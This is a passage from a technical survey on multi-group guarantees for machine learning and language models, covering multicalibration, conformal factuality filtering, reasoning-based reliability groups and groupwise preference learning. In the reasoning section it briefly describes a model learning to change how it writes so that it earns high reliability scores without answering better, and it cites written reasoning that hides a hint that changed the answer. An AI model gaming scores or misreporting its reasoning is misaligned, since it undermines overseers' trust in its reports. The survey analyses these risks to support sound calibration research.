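where P_g is the mass of the group. With ε = 0.01, the allowance for a group containing a hundredth of the population is 0.1, whereas dividing by the mass itself would give 1. The square root reflects the data available. A sample of 1/ε² examples contains about P_g/ε² members of the group, and an average over that many is accurate to about ε/√P_g.

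Balakrishnan and colleagues achieve this through step calibration, which requires the scores up to any threshold to be right on average within each group and within certain subsets defined by the competitors. The losses can be non-convex and infinite in number, as long as the total amount each one rises and falls is bounded. Their algorithm for randomized predictors needs about ε⁻² examples, and the one for fixed scores needs ε⁻³. Noarov and Roth later removed this difference.

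Step calibration also lowers the release rule's limit on the harm rate. If the operator releases a fraction r of the responses in g, the limit becomes t + ε/(r√P_g). Suppose the group from the earlier calculation has a mass of 0.025 and the operator releases 80% of its responses, which make up 0.02 of the total, as before. With the same t and ε, the limit falls from 0.035 to about 0.014.

### Competing with the best model for each group

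A developer may want to improve the model itself instead of acting on estimates of its risk. Multi-group learning addresses this directly. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, start with a benchmark class H of models and a class G of groups. They ask for a single model f that satisfies

L(f | g) ≤ min over h in H of L(h | g) + ε for every group g in G with mass at least γ,

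where L(f | g) is the model's loss within the group.

Ordinary training does not ensure this. Suppose one linear classifier is accurate for a large group and a different one is accurate for a small group. Training for average accuracy tends to produce the first, which is less accurate for the small group. If the groups do not overlap, the developer can use a separate classifier for each. If they overlap, the two classifiers may give different predictions for the shared members. There may be no single model in H that works well for both groups, so the solution usually has to combine several.

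For some losses, such as the average of the false positive and false negative rates, no model can make the best decisions for every group at once. This loss is lowest within a group when the model marks as positive the members whose risk exceeds the group's average risk. A person with a risk of 0.3 may belong to one group with an average risk of 0.1 and another with an average risk of 0.5. Marking this person as positive lowers the loss in the first group but raises it in the second.

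Rothblum and Yona prove that, under mild conditions, the losses that avoid such conflicts are exactly those for which the best prediction for each person depends only on that person's features and true probability. Common measures such as the error rate and squared error qualify because they average over individuals. For these losses, they construct f from a predictor that satisfies outcome indistinguishability. Each test checks whether the predictor's decisions do nearly as well as one benchmark model on a sample from one group. The decisions must do this well on simulated outcomes, and outcome indistinguishability means that the tests give nearly the same results on real ones. Panprediction gives another construction. For yes/no decisions, predicting positive whenever the score is at least 0.5 solves the multi-group problem.

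### Simple algorithms and their rates

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give more direct methods. The simplest, called Prepend, builds a list of rules:

1. Start with the benchmark model that has the lowest average loss.
2. Search for a group g and a benchmark model h that does better on g than the current list does, by more than a set margin.
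3. If there is one, put the rule "if x is in g, use h" at the top of the list and repeat. Otherwise stop.

A new rule may raise the loss for another group that overlaps with g, but it always lowers the average loss by at least the margin times the mass of g. If the initial average loss is 0.2, the margin is 0.04 and every group has a mass of at least 0.05, each rule lowers the average loss by at least 0.002, so the list can have at most 100 rules. Step 2 again searches a whole class, which can be computationally hard.

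Their second algorithm needs fewer examples. It treats each pair of a model and a group as an expert that is active only on inputs from that group. It goes through the data one example at a time and adjusts the experts' weights so that, on the inputs where any given expert is active, its total loss is close to that expert's. For each new input, the final model picks a random round, draws an expert using that round's weights, and uses that expert's prediction. Within a group with n_g examples, the excess loss shrinks as 1/√n_g. This is the rate a developer would get by training on that group alone, apart from a term that grows with log|G|.

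The task becomes easier if every group has a perfect model in H, even if different groups need different models. The developer can then reject any model that makes a mistake on a group, and a model that is wrong more than 5% of the time will probably make one within a few dozen examples. Without a perfect model, the developer may have to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 25%, which takes far more data. For the easier case, Tosh and Hsu train one model per group and take a majority vote among the models for all the groups an input belongs to. The error then shrinks as 1/n_g.

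The table gives the main rates and what they imply for an excess loss of ε = 0.05 and a minimum group mass of γ = 0.05. It omits constants and the factors for the sizes of G and H.

| Method | Rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rothblum and Yona | ε⁻⁸ γ⁻¹ | 500 billion |
| Prepend | ε⁻³ γ⁻² | 3.2 million |
| Weighted experts | ε⁻² γ⁻¹ | 8,000 |
| Majority vote, if every group has a perfect model | ε⁻¹ γ⁻¹ | 400 |

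The constants can be large. In the theorem for Prepend, the constant alone is more than 40,000.

The majority vote requires a finite list of groups. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends the fast rate to infinite classes of groups with finite VC dimension. The method considers every function that, on each group, agrees with some benchmark model in H, and chooses any one that makes no mistakes on the data. This collection of functions can have infinite VC dimension, which would normally make learning from a finite sample impossible. Learning is still possible here because the guarantee applies to each group separately, and within a group each function behaves like some model in H.

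Finding such a function is NP-hard, even when there are few groups and fitting a single model is easy. The hard part is choosing models that agree wherever groups overlap. If the groups are few enough to list, Ardeshir and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a model to each group on half the data, then combining the models with the weighted-experts algorithm on the other half. The result need not match a single benchmark model on any group, but its error still shrinks at the fast rate.

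### When every available model is bad

Multi-group learning compares a model only with the alternatives in H. On the four-option questions of *Global PIQA*, for example, the best score in Ekpeye was 33%. A system that sent each question to the best available model for its language would meet the multi-group guarantee with no excess error, but it would still get two thirds of the Ekpeye questions wrong.

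Rothblum and Yona warn that a developer could exploit this by filling H with models that all serve some group badly. The developer could also delete the features that identify the group, so that no function in G can express it. They recommend examining the choices of H and G separately. A larger H does not require much more data, since the amount needed grows only logarithmically with the size of H. But enlarging H helps the group only if someone can build a model that serves the group better.

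One way to get an absolute limit is to include a safe fallback in H, such as a model that always declines to answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.05. The fallback then has a loss of 0.05 in every group, so the multi-group guarantee keeps each group's loss, and therefore its rate of wrong answers, below 0.05 + ε. For Ekpeye speakers, the model would meet this limit mainly by declining to answer.

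## Calibrated reliability scores for language model outputs

The release rule needs a predictor of whether a response will cause harm. Developers can build one for a finished language model without changing it. They collect a sample of the model's responses and label each one 1 if it is correct (or safe) and 0 if not. The predictor's input x is the prompt together with the response, and its score f(x) estimates the probability that the label is 1. A multicalibration algorithm then corrects the scores. Users and operators can use the corrected scores to judge how far to trust each response, although the language model itself is no more accurate than before.

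The correction can start from any rough score. A common choice is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the words "True" and "False":

f₀(x) = p_True / (p_True + p_False).

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Another possible score is the average probability the model gave to the words in its answer. Neither score is guaranteed to be calibrated.

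### Finding groups in text

Text has no ready-made columns for defining groups, so in 2024 Detommaso and colleagues proposed two other ways to form them. One is to embed the prompts and cluster them. The other is to have a language model answer yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. The resulting groups are easy to understand, and developers can easily add questions. However, the model has to answer the questions again for every new response, which takes time and computation, and some of its answers may be wrong.

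Sometimes the text offers an obvious grouping, such as language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined eight model families in over 100 languages and found that calibration differed systematically between English and other languages. *FLaG* (2026) instead infers hidden groups from a model's internal representations and word probabilities. Each answer can belong partly to several groups, and FLaG combines evidence from them to rank answers by how likely they are to be true.

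Detommaso and colleagues tested their approach with four language models on six sets of questions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the original patching algorithm reduced the mean squared error of the scores from 0.305 to 0.252. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the actual accuracy of the answers in the same score interval, reduced it to 0.230 even though it uses no groups. The patching algorithm had overfitted because many of its cells held very few examples.

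Detommaso and colleagues made three changes. Their algorithm patches all of a group's scores above or below some value, rather than only those in one interval, so each patch uses more examples. Each patch can stretch or compress the scores as well as shift them. The algorithm also stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls, or when the next cell is too small. The error on MMLU fell to 0.225, compared with 0.224 for a logistic regression on the groups, which aims only for multiaccuracy.

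Another test measured calibration on 16 MMLU topics, using groups based on a model's yes/no answers instead of the topic labels. The improved algorithm had the lowest calibration error on ten topics. In law, it reduced the average squared gap between score and accuracy from 0.126 to 0.009, while histogram binning reduced it to 0.048. In political science, histogram binning did better (0.022 versus 0.044).

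### Groups based on written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses this text to form further groups. A developer may need trustworthy scores on a particular topic, such as medicine. Groups based on reasoning need not matter in themselves, but they can expose errors that topic groups hide.

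One example comes from MMLU questions about computer security. Fedorova and colleagues had already multicalibrated the scores on topics, and they looked at the held-out answers with scores between 70% and 80%:

| Written reasoning | Answers | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats several answers as plausible | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

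The scores look well calibrated for the topic only because two large errors cancel. The paper presents this small example as an illustration, so the results on whole question sets are stronger evidence.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered questions from MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and two short-answer sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. Clustering the questions gave 27 to 42 overlapping topic groups per set. A second model, Gemma4-31B, then read only Qwen3-8B's reasoning and answered ten yes/no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, retracts an earlier claim, checks a key step in another way, or leaves a contradiction unresolved.

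Fedorova and colleagues ran the same patching algorithm with different sets of groups and measured the Brier error, the mean squared difference between score and label, on held-out questions. The first row of the table follows from the model's accuracy on each set:

| Scores | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
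| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups reduced the error by 11.3%, 15.0%, 12.4% and 4.5%. The last improvement is the least certain, because the difference of 0.005 is only slightly larger than the standard error of each score. On the two multiple-choice sets, histogram binning was hardly better than giving every answer the same score, so the model's own True/False judgement provided almost no usable information there, and nearly all the improvement came from the groups.

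On all four sets, using reasoning groups alone also calibrated the scores within topics better than histogram binning did. In several MMLU topics, histogram binning overrated answers with high initial scores whose reasoning expressed uncertainty, and underrated the other answers with high initial scores. A single correction for this error helped in all of these topics.

The results for the worst topic are less reassuring. Adding reasoning groups lowered its average squared calibration gap on MMLU-Pro from 0.066 to 0.058, but raised it on TriviaQA from 0.046 to 0.066. On PopQA it was 0.096, or a typical gap of about 31 percentage points. Some of this is chance, since the smallest topics had only about 40 held-out answers.

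The method does not need a large model to label the reasoning. Adding the groups still reduced the Brier error on every set when Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning or when the smaller Qwen3-4B did the labelling. Groups based only on the length of the reasoning and how often it contained phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think" also reduced the error on every set, although the reduction on PopQA was tiny.

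An extension to unsafe responses used BeaverTails, a set of requests and responses that people have labelled for safety. Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether these responses were safe, instead of writing its own. Adding the ten reasoning questions to topic groups barely changed the Brier error, from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five more questions, written for safety, reduced it to 0.102. Although the Brier error fell, the worst topic's squared calibration gap rose from 0.068 with topic groups alone to 0.106 with all fifteen questions added.

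### When an additional group helps

For algorithms that always apply the most valuable patch available, Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding a group can reduce the final error only if, at some step, the group yields a more valuable patch than any existing group, or if the predictor is still miscalibrated on it after the algorithm has finished patching the existing groups. Otherwise, adding the group never changes what the algorithm does.

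Meeting a condition does not guarantee an improvement. One of the paper's examples has three equally common kinds of prompt:

| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of a correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Initial score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After patching the group "A or B" | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| After adding the group "everyone" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With only the group "A or B", the algorithm corrects A and B separately because they have different scores. The mean squared distance from the true chances falls from 0.48 to 0.05. If the class also contains "everyone", the most valuable first patch covers A and C, the prompts with a score of 0.2. Their average accuracy is 0.8, so the algorithm raises both scores to 0.8. B already has that score, and the remaining calibration errors are within the example's loose tolerance, so the algorithm stops at a mean squared distance of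 0.24.

A stricter tolerance would not fully fix the problem. A and B now have the same score, and every group in the class contains both or neither, so no later patch can separate them. Multicalibration still holds and each patch reduced the error, but choosing the patch that looks best at each step can lead to a worse final result, so the benefit of reasoning groups has to be measured.

### Reasoning that does not reflect the computation

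A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues cite experiments in which a misleading hint changed a model's answer but never appeared in its reasoning. The reasoning can still help with calibration. If answers whose reasoning expresses doubt are wrong more often than their scores imply, lowering those scores makes them more accurate, whatever caused the pattern.

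The scores stay calibrated only if the link between how the model writes and how often it is right persists. Fedorova and colleagues keep the scores out of training, so training doesn't push the model to change how it writes. In the computer security example, the corrected scores would be about 50% for the 34 answers whose reasoning considers alternatives and 91% for the other 53. If a developer rewarded the model for high scores, it could learn to stop writing about alternatives without answering any better. All 87 answers would then score about 91%, while their accuracy stayed at 75%. The calibration data would no longer match the model's behaviour, and the developer would need new labels to restore the guarantee.

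The guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration data. Detommaso and colleagues note that it does not cover prompts designed to produce misleading scores. Fedorova and colleagues tested a milder change by calibrating on one question set and evaluating on another. Using topic and reasoning groups together gave a lower Brier error than topic groups alone in all twelve combinations, and reasoning groups alone did better still in eleven. But the scores could still be poor. With both kinds of group, calibrating on MMLU gave an error of 0.259 on PopQA, compared with 0.109 after calibrating on PopQA itself. Assigning every PopQA answer a score of 21%, the model's accuracy on that set, would have given an error of 0.166.

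### Labels from imperfect judges

The four question sets have reference answers, so a program can label the responses. Most real prompts have no reference answers, so developers often use another language model to judge the responses. A predictor trained on these judgments learns the judge's mistakes, just as one trained on doctors' diagnoses learns to underdiagnose an illness that the doctors often miss.

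*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describe ways to correct an LLM judge's average score. One way is to have people label a small sample too, then subtract the average difference between the judge's labels and theirs from the judge's overall average. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 responses. On the sample, the judge accepts 82% and people accept 77%. The judge's rate is 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 75%.

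Calibration needs such a correction for every score interval. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that this is still much easier than working out which individual labels are wrong, because only the average error in each interval matters. Multicalibration needs the average error in each cell, which takes many more human labels. Suppose people check 100 responses in a cell with a true accuracy of 75%, and the judge disagrees with them on 15% and overestimates accuracy by 5 points. By the formula in *Efficient Inference*, the corrected estimate has a standard error of at least 3.8 points, however many responses the judge labels. The 100 human labels alone would give a standard error of 4.3 points, so adding the judge's labels improves the estimate only a little. People can also run this check only for groups they have thought of, and the judge may favour a kind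 of response that nobody has named.

### Scoring the claims in a long answer

A biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so one score for the whole text gives the reader little information. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) calibrated a separate score for each claim. They had the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral write biographies of 8,541 people. A language model split the texts into claims and labelled each one true or false, so the results depend on automated labels. Liu and Wu defined 77 overlapping groups of people using attributes from Wikidata, a public database, and pairs of these attributes.

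One initial score was the fraction of repeated biographies that contained the same claim. For Llama 2, Platt scaling, which ignores groups, reduced the average squared calibration error of this score to 0.00022 overall, but the error in the worst group was 0.058. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of 1.5 and 24 percentage points. The patching algorithm reduced the gap in the worst group to about 12 points. Adding group membership to the regression reduced it to about 8 and also slightly improved calibration over the whole population.

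### Guarantees for a whole answer

Even if each claim is 95% likely to be true, an answer with 20 independent claims has only a 36% chance of containing no errors. Conformal prediction can control this chance by removing doubtful claims. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced a method of this kind in 2024:

1. Split each answer in a labelled calibration set into claims and give each claim a confidence score.
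2. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff at which all the remaining claims are true. If the true claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and a false one scores 0.6, the cutoff must be just above 0.6.
3. Sort these cutoffs. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest.
4. Remove every claim in a new answer that scores below this cutoff.

If the new answer comes from the same distribution, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. That cutoff therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, however poor the confidence scores are. Poor scores only make the method remove more true claims.

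The 90% is an average over all prompts. When Liu and Wu applied this method to their biographies, the share of error-free answers was close to the target overall, but in some settings the average group missed it by around 10 percentage points. Methods that used the groups came closer, although they helped less than they had with single claims.

If groups do not overlap, a developer can calibrate a separate cutoff for each. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles the harder case of overlapping groups by making the cutoff a sum of amounts, one for each group the input belongs to, and choosing the amounts by quantile regression. For a 90% target, the regression applies a penalty of 0.9 for each unit a cutoff is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high. Minimizing the total penalty leaves about 10% of the members of every group needing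 a higher cutoff than they get.

Ordinary quantile regression fits the calibration data too closely and can miss the target on new inputs. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include the new input in the regression. The cutoff it needs is unknown, so the method considers every possible value and keeps those consistent with the resulting fit. The new input is then treated exactly like the calibration examples, and for every group G in the list 𝒢,

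1 − α ≤ Pr[success | x in G] ≤ 1 − α + |𝒢| / ((n + 1) · Pr(G)).

Here α is the allowed failure rate, |𝒢| is the number of groups and n is the number of calibration examples. With 10,000 examples, 20 groups and a target of 90%, the success rate in a group that makes up 5% of the population is between 90% and about 94%. A randomized version achieves exactly 90%.

This guarantee resembles multiaccuracy because it holds for each group but not for each score within a group. It is an average over possible calibration samples, so the result from a particular sample can be somewhat better or worse. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the method requires extra computation for each new input and, in its experiments, produced much larger prediction sets than necessary. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to overlapping groups that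 depend on the correct label as well as the input.

### How much of the answer remains

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied this approach to biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo, grouped by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They allowed up to three false claims per biography, because a stricter target would have removed too much text. The share of biographies within this limit varied with the subject's popularity when they used a single cutoff, but was close to the target in every group when the cutoff depended on the group. The group-dependent cutoffs kept fewer claims about obscure people.

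With a target of a 90% chance of no false claims, filtering removed almost all of a medical answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Cherian and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to learn a better confidence score by combining several scores, which raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. The other is to let the guaranteed probability vary between answers. The shingles answer then stays almost complete, with a stated 63% chance of containing no false claims.

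The stated probabilities must then be calibrated. The method can ensure that, among answers on a given topic with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, the share without false claims matches the average stated probability. This is close to multicalibration for whole answers. In the medical experiment, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, but the labels again came from a language model, which compared the claims with reference answers, some of which were also machine-written.

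Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object that medicine and law need a fixed error rate. Their method keeps the rate fixed and is designed to remove fewer true claims. It combines several language models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true, sorts the claims from most to least certain, and keeps them for as long as the running product of their probabilities stays at or above a cutoff. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, the products are 0.99, 0.96 and 0.86, so a cutoff of 0.9 keeps two claims. Each group has its own cutoff, but the groups cannot overlap. Small groups get the same guarantee through stricter cutoffs. A group with fewer than nine calibration answers can have a 90% guarantee only if the filter removes every claim.

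Another option is to return several complete answers, at least one of which is probably correct. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) builds on the method of Gibbs and colleagues to make the cutoff depend on features of the prompt, such as its difficulty. In the paper's simulations, the answers returned under a single cutoff included a correct one too rarely for hard prompts and more often than necessary for easy ones, while the adjusted cutoffs kept the rate near the 90% target throughout. The user still has to work out which answer is correct.

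An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under all the filtering guarantees. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models that receive reference documents with each question. At high targets, many filtered answers were empty or contained too little information to be useful. The guarantee also failed when the test questions differed from the calibration questions or when the researchers added distracting material. They therefore propose reporting how often a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question.

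## Groupwise guarantees for what a language model generates

Scoring, filtering or withholding responses leaves the language model unchanged. If a developer wants the model itself to write better responses for every group, the guarantee has to cover the policy, which is the (possibly random) rule that maps a prompt and its context to a response.

Groupwise guarantees are harder to give for generated text than for predictions of a yes/no outcome. Even a short response has more possible versions than any dataset could contain, so an auditor cannot count how often each one occurs. The outcomes also depend on the policy. A better rain forecast doesn't change the weather, but a new policy produces new responses that nobody has labelled. Finally, many prompts have no single correct response. One user wants a short answer and another wants every step, so someone has to decide whose preferences count.

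Some researchers compare the model's text with existing text and require that no test can distinguish the two. Others compare the model's text with what members of each group prefer.

### Text that tests cannot tell from real text

Outcome indistinguishability requires that no test in a family can tell simulated outcomes from real ones, and it can also be applied to text. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves it one step at a time. In each round, the algorithm sees the text so far, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and then sees the real next token. A test takes the text so far and a next token, and returns a number. The algorithm succeeds if every test's average over many rounds is nearly the same for real tokens as for tokens drawn from the algorithm's probabilities.

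Farina and Perdomo turn this into a multicalibration problem with vectors in place of single probabilities. Let y be a vector with a 1 in the position of the real token and 0 everywhere else, and let μ be the vector of predicted probabilities. Let h(x, μ) list the numbers that a test would return for each possible token. The test returns h · y for the real token and h · μ on average for a simulated one, so the difference is

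h(x, μ) · (y − μ).

For a yes/no outcome, this is the product of a group function and the error y − p(x). If the average of this product stays close to zero for every h in a class, no test in the class can distinguish the tokens. For numerical outcomes, the vector can include y, y² and higher powers, so tests can also check the spread of the outcomes.

The algorithm chooses each forecast so that the tests' accumulated errors stay small whichever token comes next. It therefore needs no assumption about where the text comes from. After T rounds the average error is of order 1/√T, the best possible rate. The guarantee also covers some infinite families of tests, which the algorithm does not have to check one by one.

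In the paper's language example, the tests are linear functions of an embedding of the text so far. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for Portuguese text and 0 for all other text, and the squared length of the embedding is at most 4. One test checks how often a particular word comes next in Portuguese. The paper's bound for this test is 4√(4/T), or 0.008 after a million tokens. This bounds the error averaged over all text, so if 1% of the text is Portuguese, the error within Portuguese could be as large as 0.8. After a billion tokens, the bound within Portuguese falls to about 0.025.

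Farina and Perdomo claim only that the chosen tests find no difference, not that the probabilities are close to any true distribution. Linear tests of an embedding are too simple to check whether most answers are true. In this example, the algorithm always continues the real text. A chatbot continues its own text, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

### What next-token training already guarantees

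Developers train language models to minimise next-token loss, which is high when the model gives the real next token a low probability. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that this training can make the k-token passages a model generates indistinguishable from its training text, even though nobody specifies any tests for telling them apart.

In this setting, a test takes as input the beginning of a real document, followed by either the document's next k tokens or k tokens from the model, and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 in the two cases, averaged over all positions in the text. The theorem covers every test that a recurrent neural network of limited size and running time can compute. Such a network reads text one token at a time and stores information in a fixed set of nodes.

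The proof resembles the argument that every patch lowers the squared error. If a test d has an advantage of α because it outputs 1 more often on the model's text than on real text, we can multiply the model's probability for each k-token continuation by e^(−αd) and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. This makes the continuations that the test flags less likely and lowers the loss per token by at least α²/4k. The corrected model has to contain the test, which makes it slightly larger. So if a slightly larger model cannot lower the loss by ε²/4k, no test in the family has an advantage above ε.

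This leads to a simple training procedure. A model that gives all V possible tokens the same probability has a loss of ln V. As the model grows, its loss can therefore fall by ε²/4k at most 4k · ln V/ε² times. The developer picks a size at random from a list ten times that long, then trains one model of that size and one of the next size up. With at least 90% probability, the larger model's loss is less than ε²/4k lower, so the smaller model is indistinguishable from the training text.

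The theorem covers groups even though its statement does not mention them. A test can be designed to output 1 exactly when the prompt belongs to some group and the continuation has some property, such as containing an arithmetic mistake. The guarantee therefore applies to every combination of group and property that a small recurrent network can recognise, whether or not anyone listed the group. As usual, the guarantee is weaker for small groups. If a group makes up a fraction μ of the positions in the text, the difference within the group can be as large as ε/μ.

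A model with this guarantee can be very large and slow to run. For tests of size up to ℓ, the model's size is of order k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million times ℓ + 10, ignoring constant factors. For the same k and ε, the upper limit on its running time is a number with about 4,000 digits, because each correction in the proof considers every possible continuation of k tokens.

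Some texts probably require a long running time. Cao and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A small network can check an answer by multiplying the factors and testing that they are prime, so an indistinguishable model would have to find the factors, which computer scientists believe is infeasible for large enough numbers. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest loss possible for the model's size and running time. It does not establish how many documents this takes, and it applies to recurrent networks, whereas most current language models are transformers.

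### A model that copies its data copies the faults

A guarantee that a model's output is indistinguishable from its training text is only as good as that text. Suppose that 30% of the medical answers to less fluent writers in the training text are wrong, and that a small network can recognise both the writers and the mistakes. If medical answers to these writers make up a tenth of the text and ε is 0.01, the model's error rate in this group must lie between 20% and 40%, so a model that was wrong only 5% of the time would violate the guarantee.

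The reference text must therefore show acceptable behaviour towards every group. A hospital might use answers that specialists have written and checked, although checking a random sample can still miss a group that the answers serve badly.

### What comparisons reveal about users' welfare

Developers who have no acceptable text to imitate can ask people which responses they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. Theorists usually describe the choices with the Bradley–Terry model. If a user gets utility u(a) from response a and u(b) from response b, both between 0 and 1, the user prefers a with probability

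σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A larger β makes choices more reliable. At β = 2, someone who gets a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from the other picks the better one 88% of the time.

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's choices, as if they all came from a single user. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm this can do. It defines distortion, which is 1 at best, as the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves in the worst case.

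If each user makes only one comparison, some distortion is unavoidable, however many users take part. For example, suppose β = 2 and 11.6% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The other 88.4% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The few users with strong preferences choose reliably, but the rest choose almost at random, so every response wins half of its comparisons and A can't be identified from the results. A's average utility is 0.116, compared with 0.088 for each of the others. With many responses to choose from, a method will almost always miss A, so the distortion is about 1.31.

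Gölz and colleagues prove that the unavoidable worst-case distortion is

(β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

This is about 1.31 at β = 2, 2.07 at β = 4 and 5 at β = 10. The worst case gets worse as choices become more reliable, because a user who always picks the preferred response doesn't show how strongly they prefer it.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this optimum. It looks for a lottery, meaning a probability for each response, that no other lottery beats on average in head-to-head comparisons across the population. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. When the policy has to stay close to the original model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit. According to Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, whose own method builds on NLHF, later work shows that capping the rewards brings RLHF's distortion back to the order of β.

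More information about users would help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can learn to rank responses by average reward without information about the people who compared them. Repeated comparisons by the same person are one source of this information, but they are scarce. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

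### Groupwise learning from human feedback

NLHF's guarantee covers the average user, so NLHF can still serve a group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to each of K groups, which the developer lists in advance and which may overlap. Its method, GLHF, handles one prompt with m fixed candidate responses. Each user compares one pair of responses, and the user's context, such as account settings or stored memories, shows which groups the user belongs to. GLHF then learns a policy that gives each combination of memberships a lottery over the responses.

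As in multi-group learning, training separately for each group would work only if the groups did not overlap, because each user can receive only one lottery. Training separately for every combination of group memberships would leave little data for each combination.

GLHF instead gives every group its own lottery and a weight:

1. When a user arrives, GLHF mixes the lotteries of that user's groups according to their weights.
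2. It draws one response from this mix and another at random from the remaining responses, and asks the user to choose.
3. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery towards the winner and away from the loser. A group's weight rises if the result favours its lottery over the mix, and falls if the result favours the mix.
4. For a new user, the final policy picks one of the past rounds at random and uses that round's mix for the user's groups.

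The weights prevent any group's lottery from doing much better than the policy within that group, and the shifts in step 3 prevent any other fixed lottery from doing much better than the group's own. Tosh and Hsu used a similar structure of weighted experts to solve the corresponding problem for predictors.

The guarantee concerns exploitability. For a given group, this is the largest margin, on average over the group's members, by which any single lottery beats the policy. The margin is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so an exploitability of 0.1 means that no lottery wins more than 55% of comparisons against the policy. Let T be the number of comparisons and p_k the mass of group k. With probability at least 1 − δ, every group on the list satisfies

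exploitability ≤ 8√(RH/(T · p_k)) + 8RH/(T · p_k).

Here R is m − 1, but it would be m(m − 1)/2 if the algorithm chose both responses at random in step 2. In all but very small problems, H is τ + ln(2K/δ) + ln(K(1 + ½ ln(T + 1))), where τ limits how far each lottery may move from a reference lottery.

As with multicalibration, the number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups. Suppose there are four responses, τ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, and the developer wants an exploitability of at most 0.1 for a group containing a tenth of the users. The developer then needs about 1.9 million comparisons for six groups, 4.0 million for a thousand and 6.7 million for a million. Group size has a larger effect, since halving p_k, the group's share of users, doubles the number of comparisons.

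### From winning comparisons to welfare

Brodkey and colleagues turn exploitability into a statement about utility by assuming the Bradley–Terry model and applying an inequality from Gölz and colleagues. By this inequality, when β = 2, the policy's margin is at most u − 0.76v, where u is the user's utility from the policy's response and v is their utility from a competing response.

When u is larger than v, the margin is at most u − v, because the curve of the margin against the difference in utility has a slope of 1 at zero and then flattens. When v is larger, the policy loses by at least 0.76(v − u), because the curve lies above the straight line from the origin to its value of 0.76 at a difference of 1. Together, these bounds imply the inequality.

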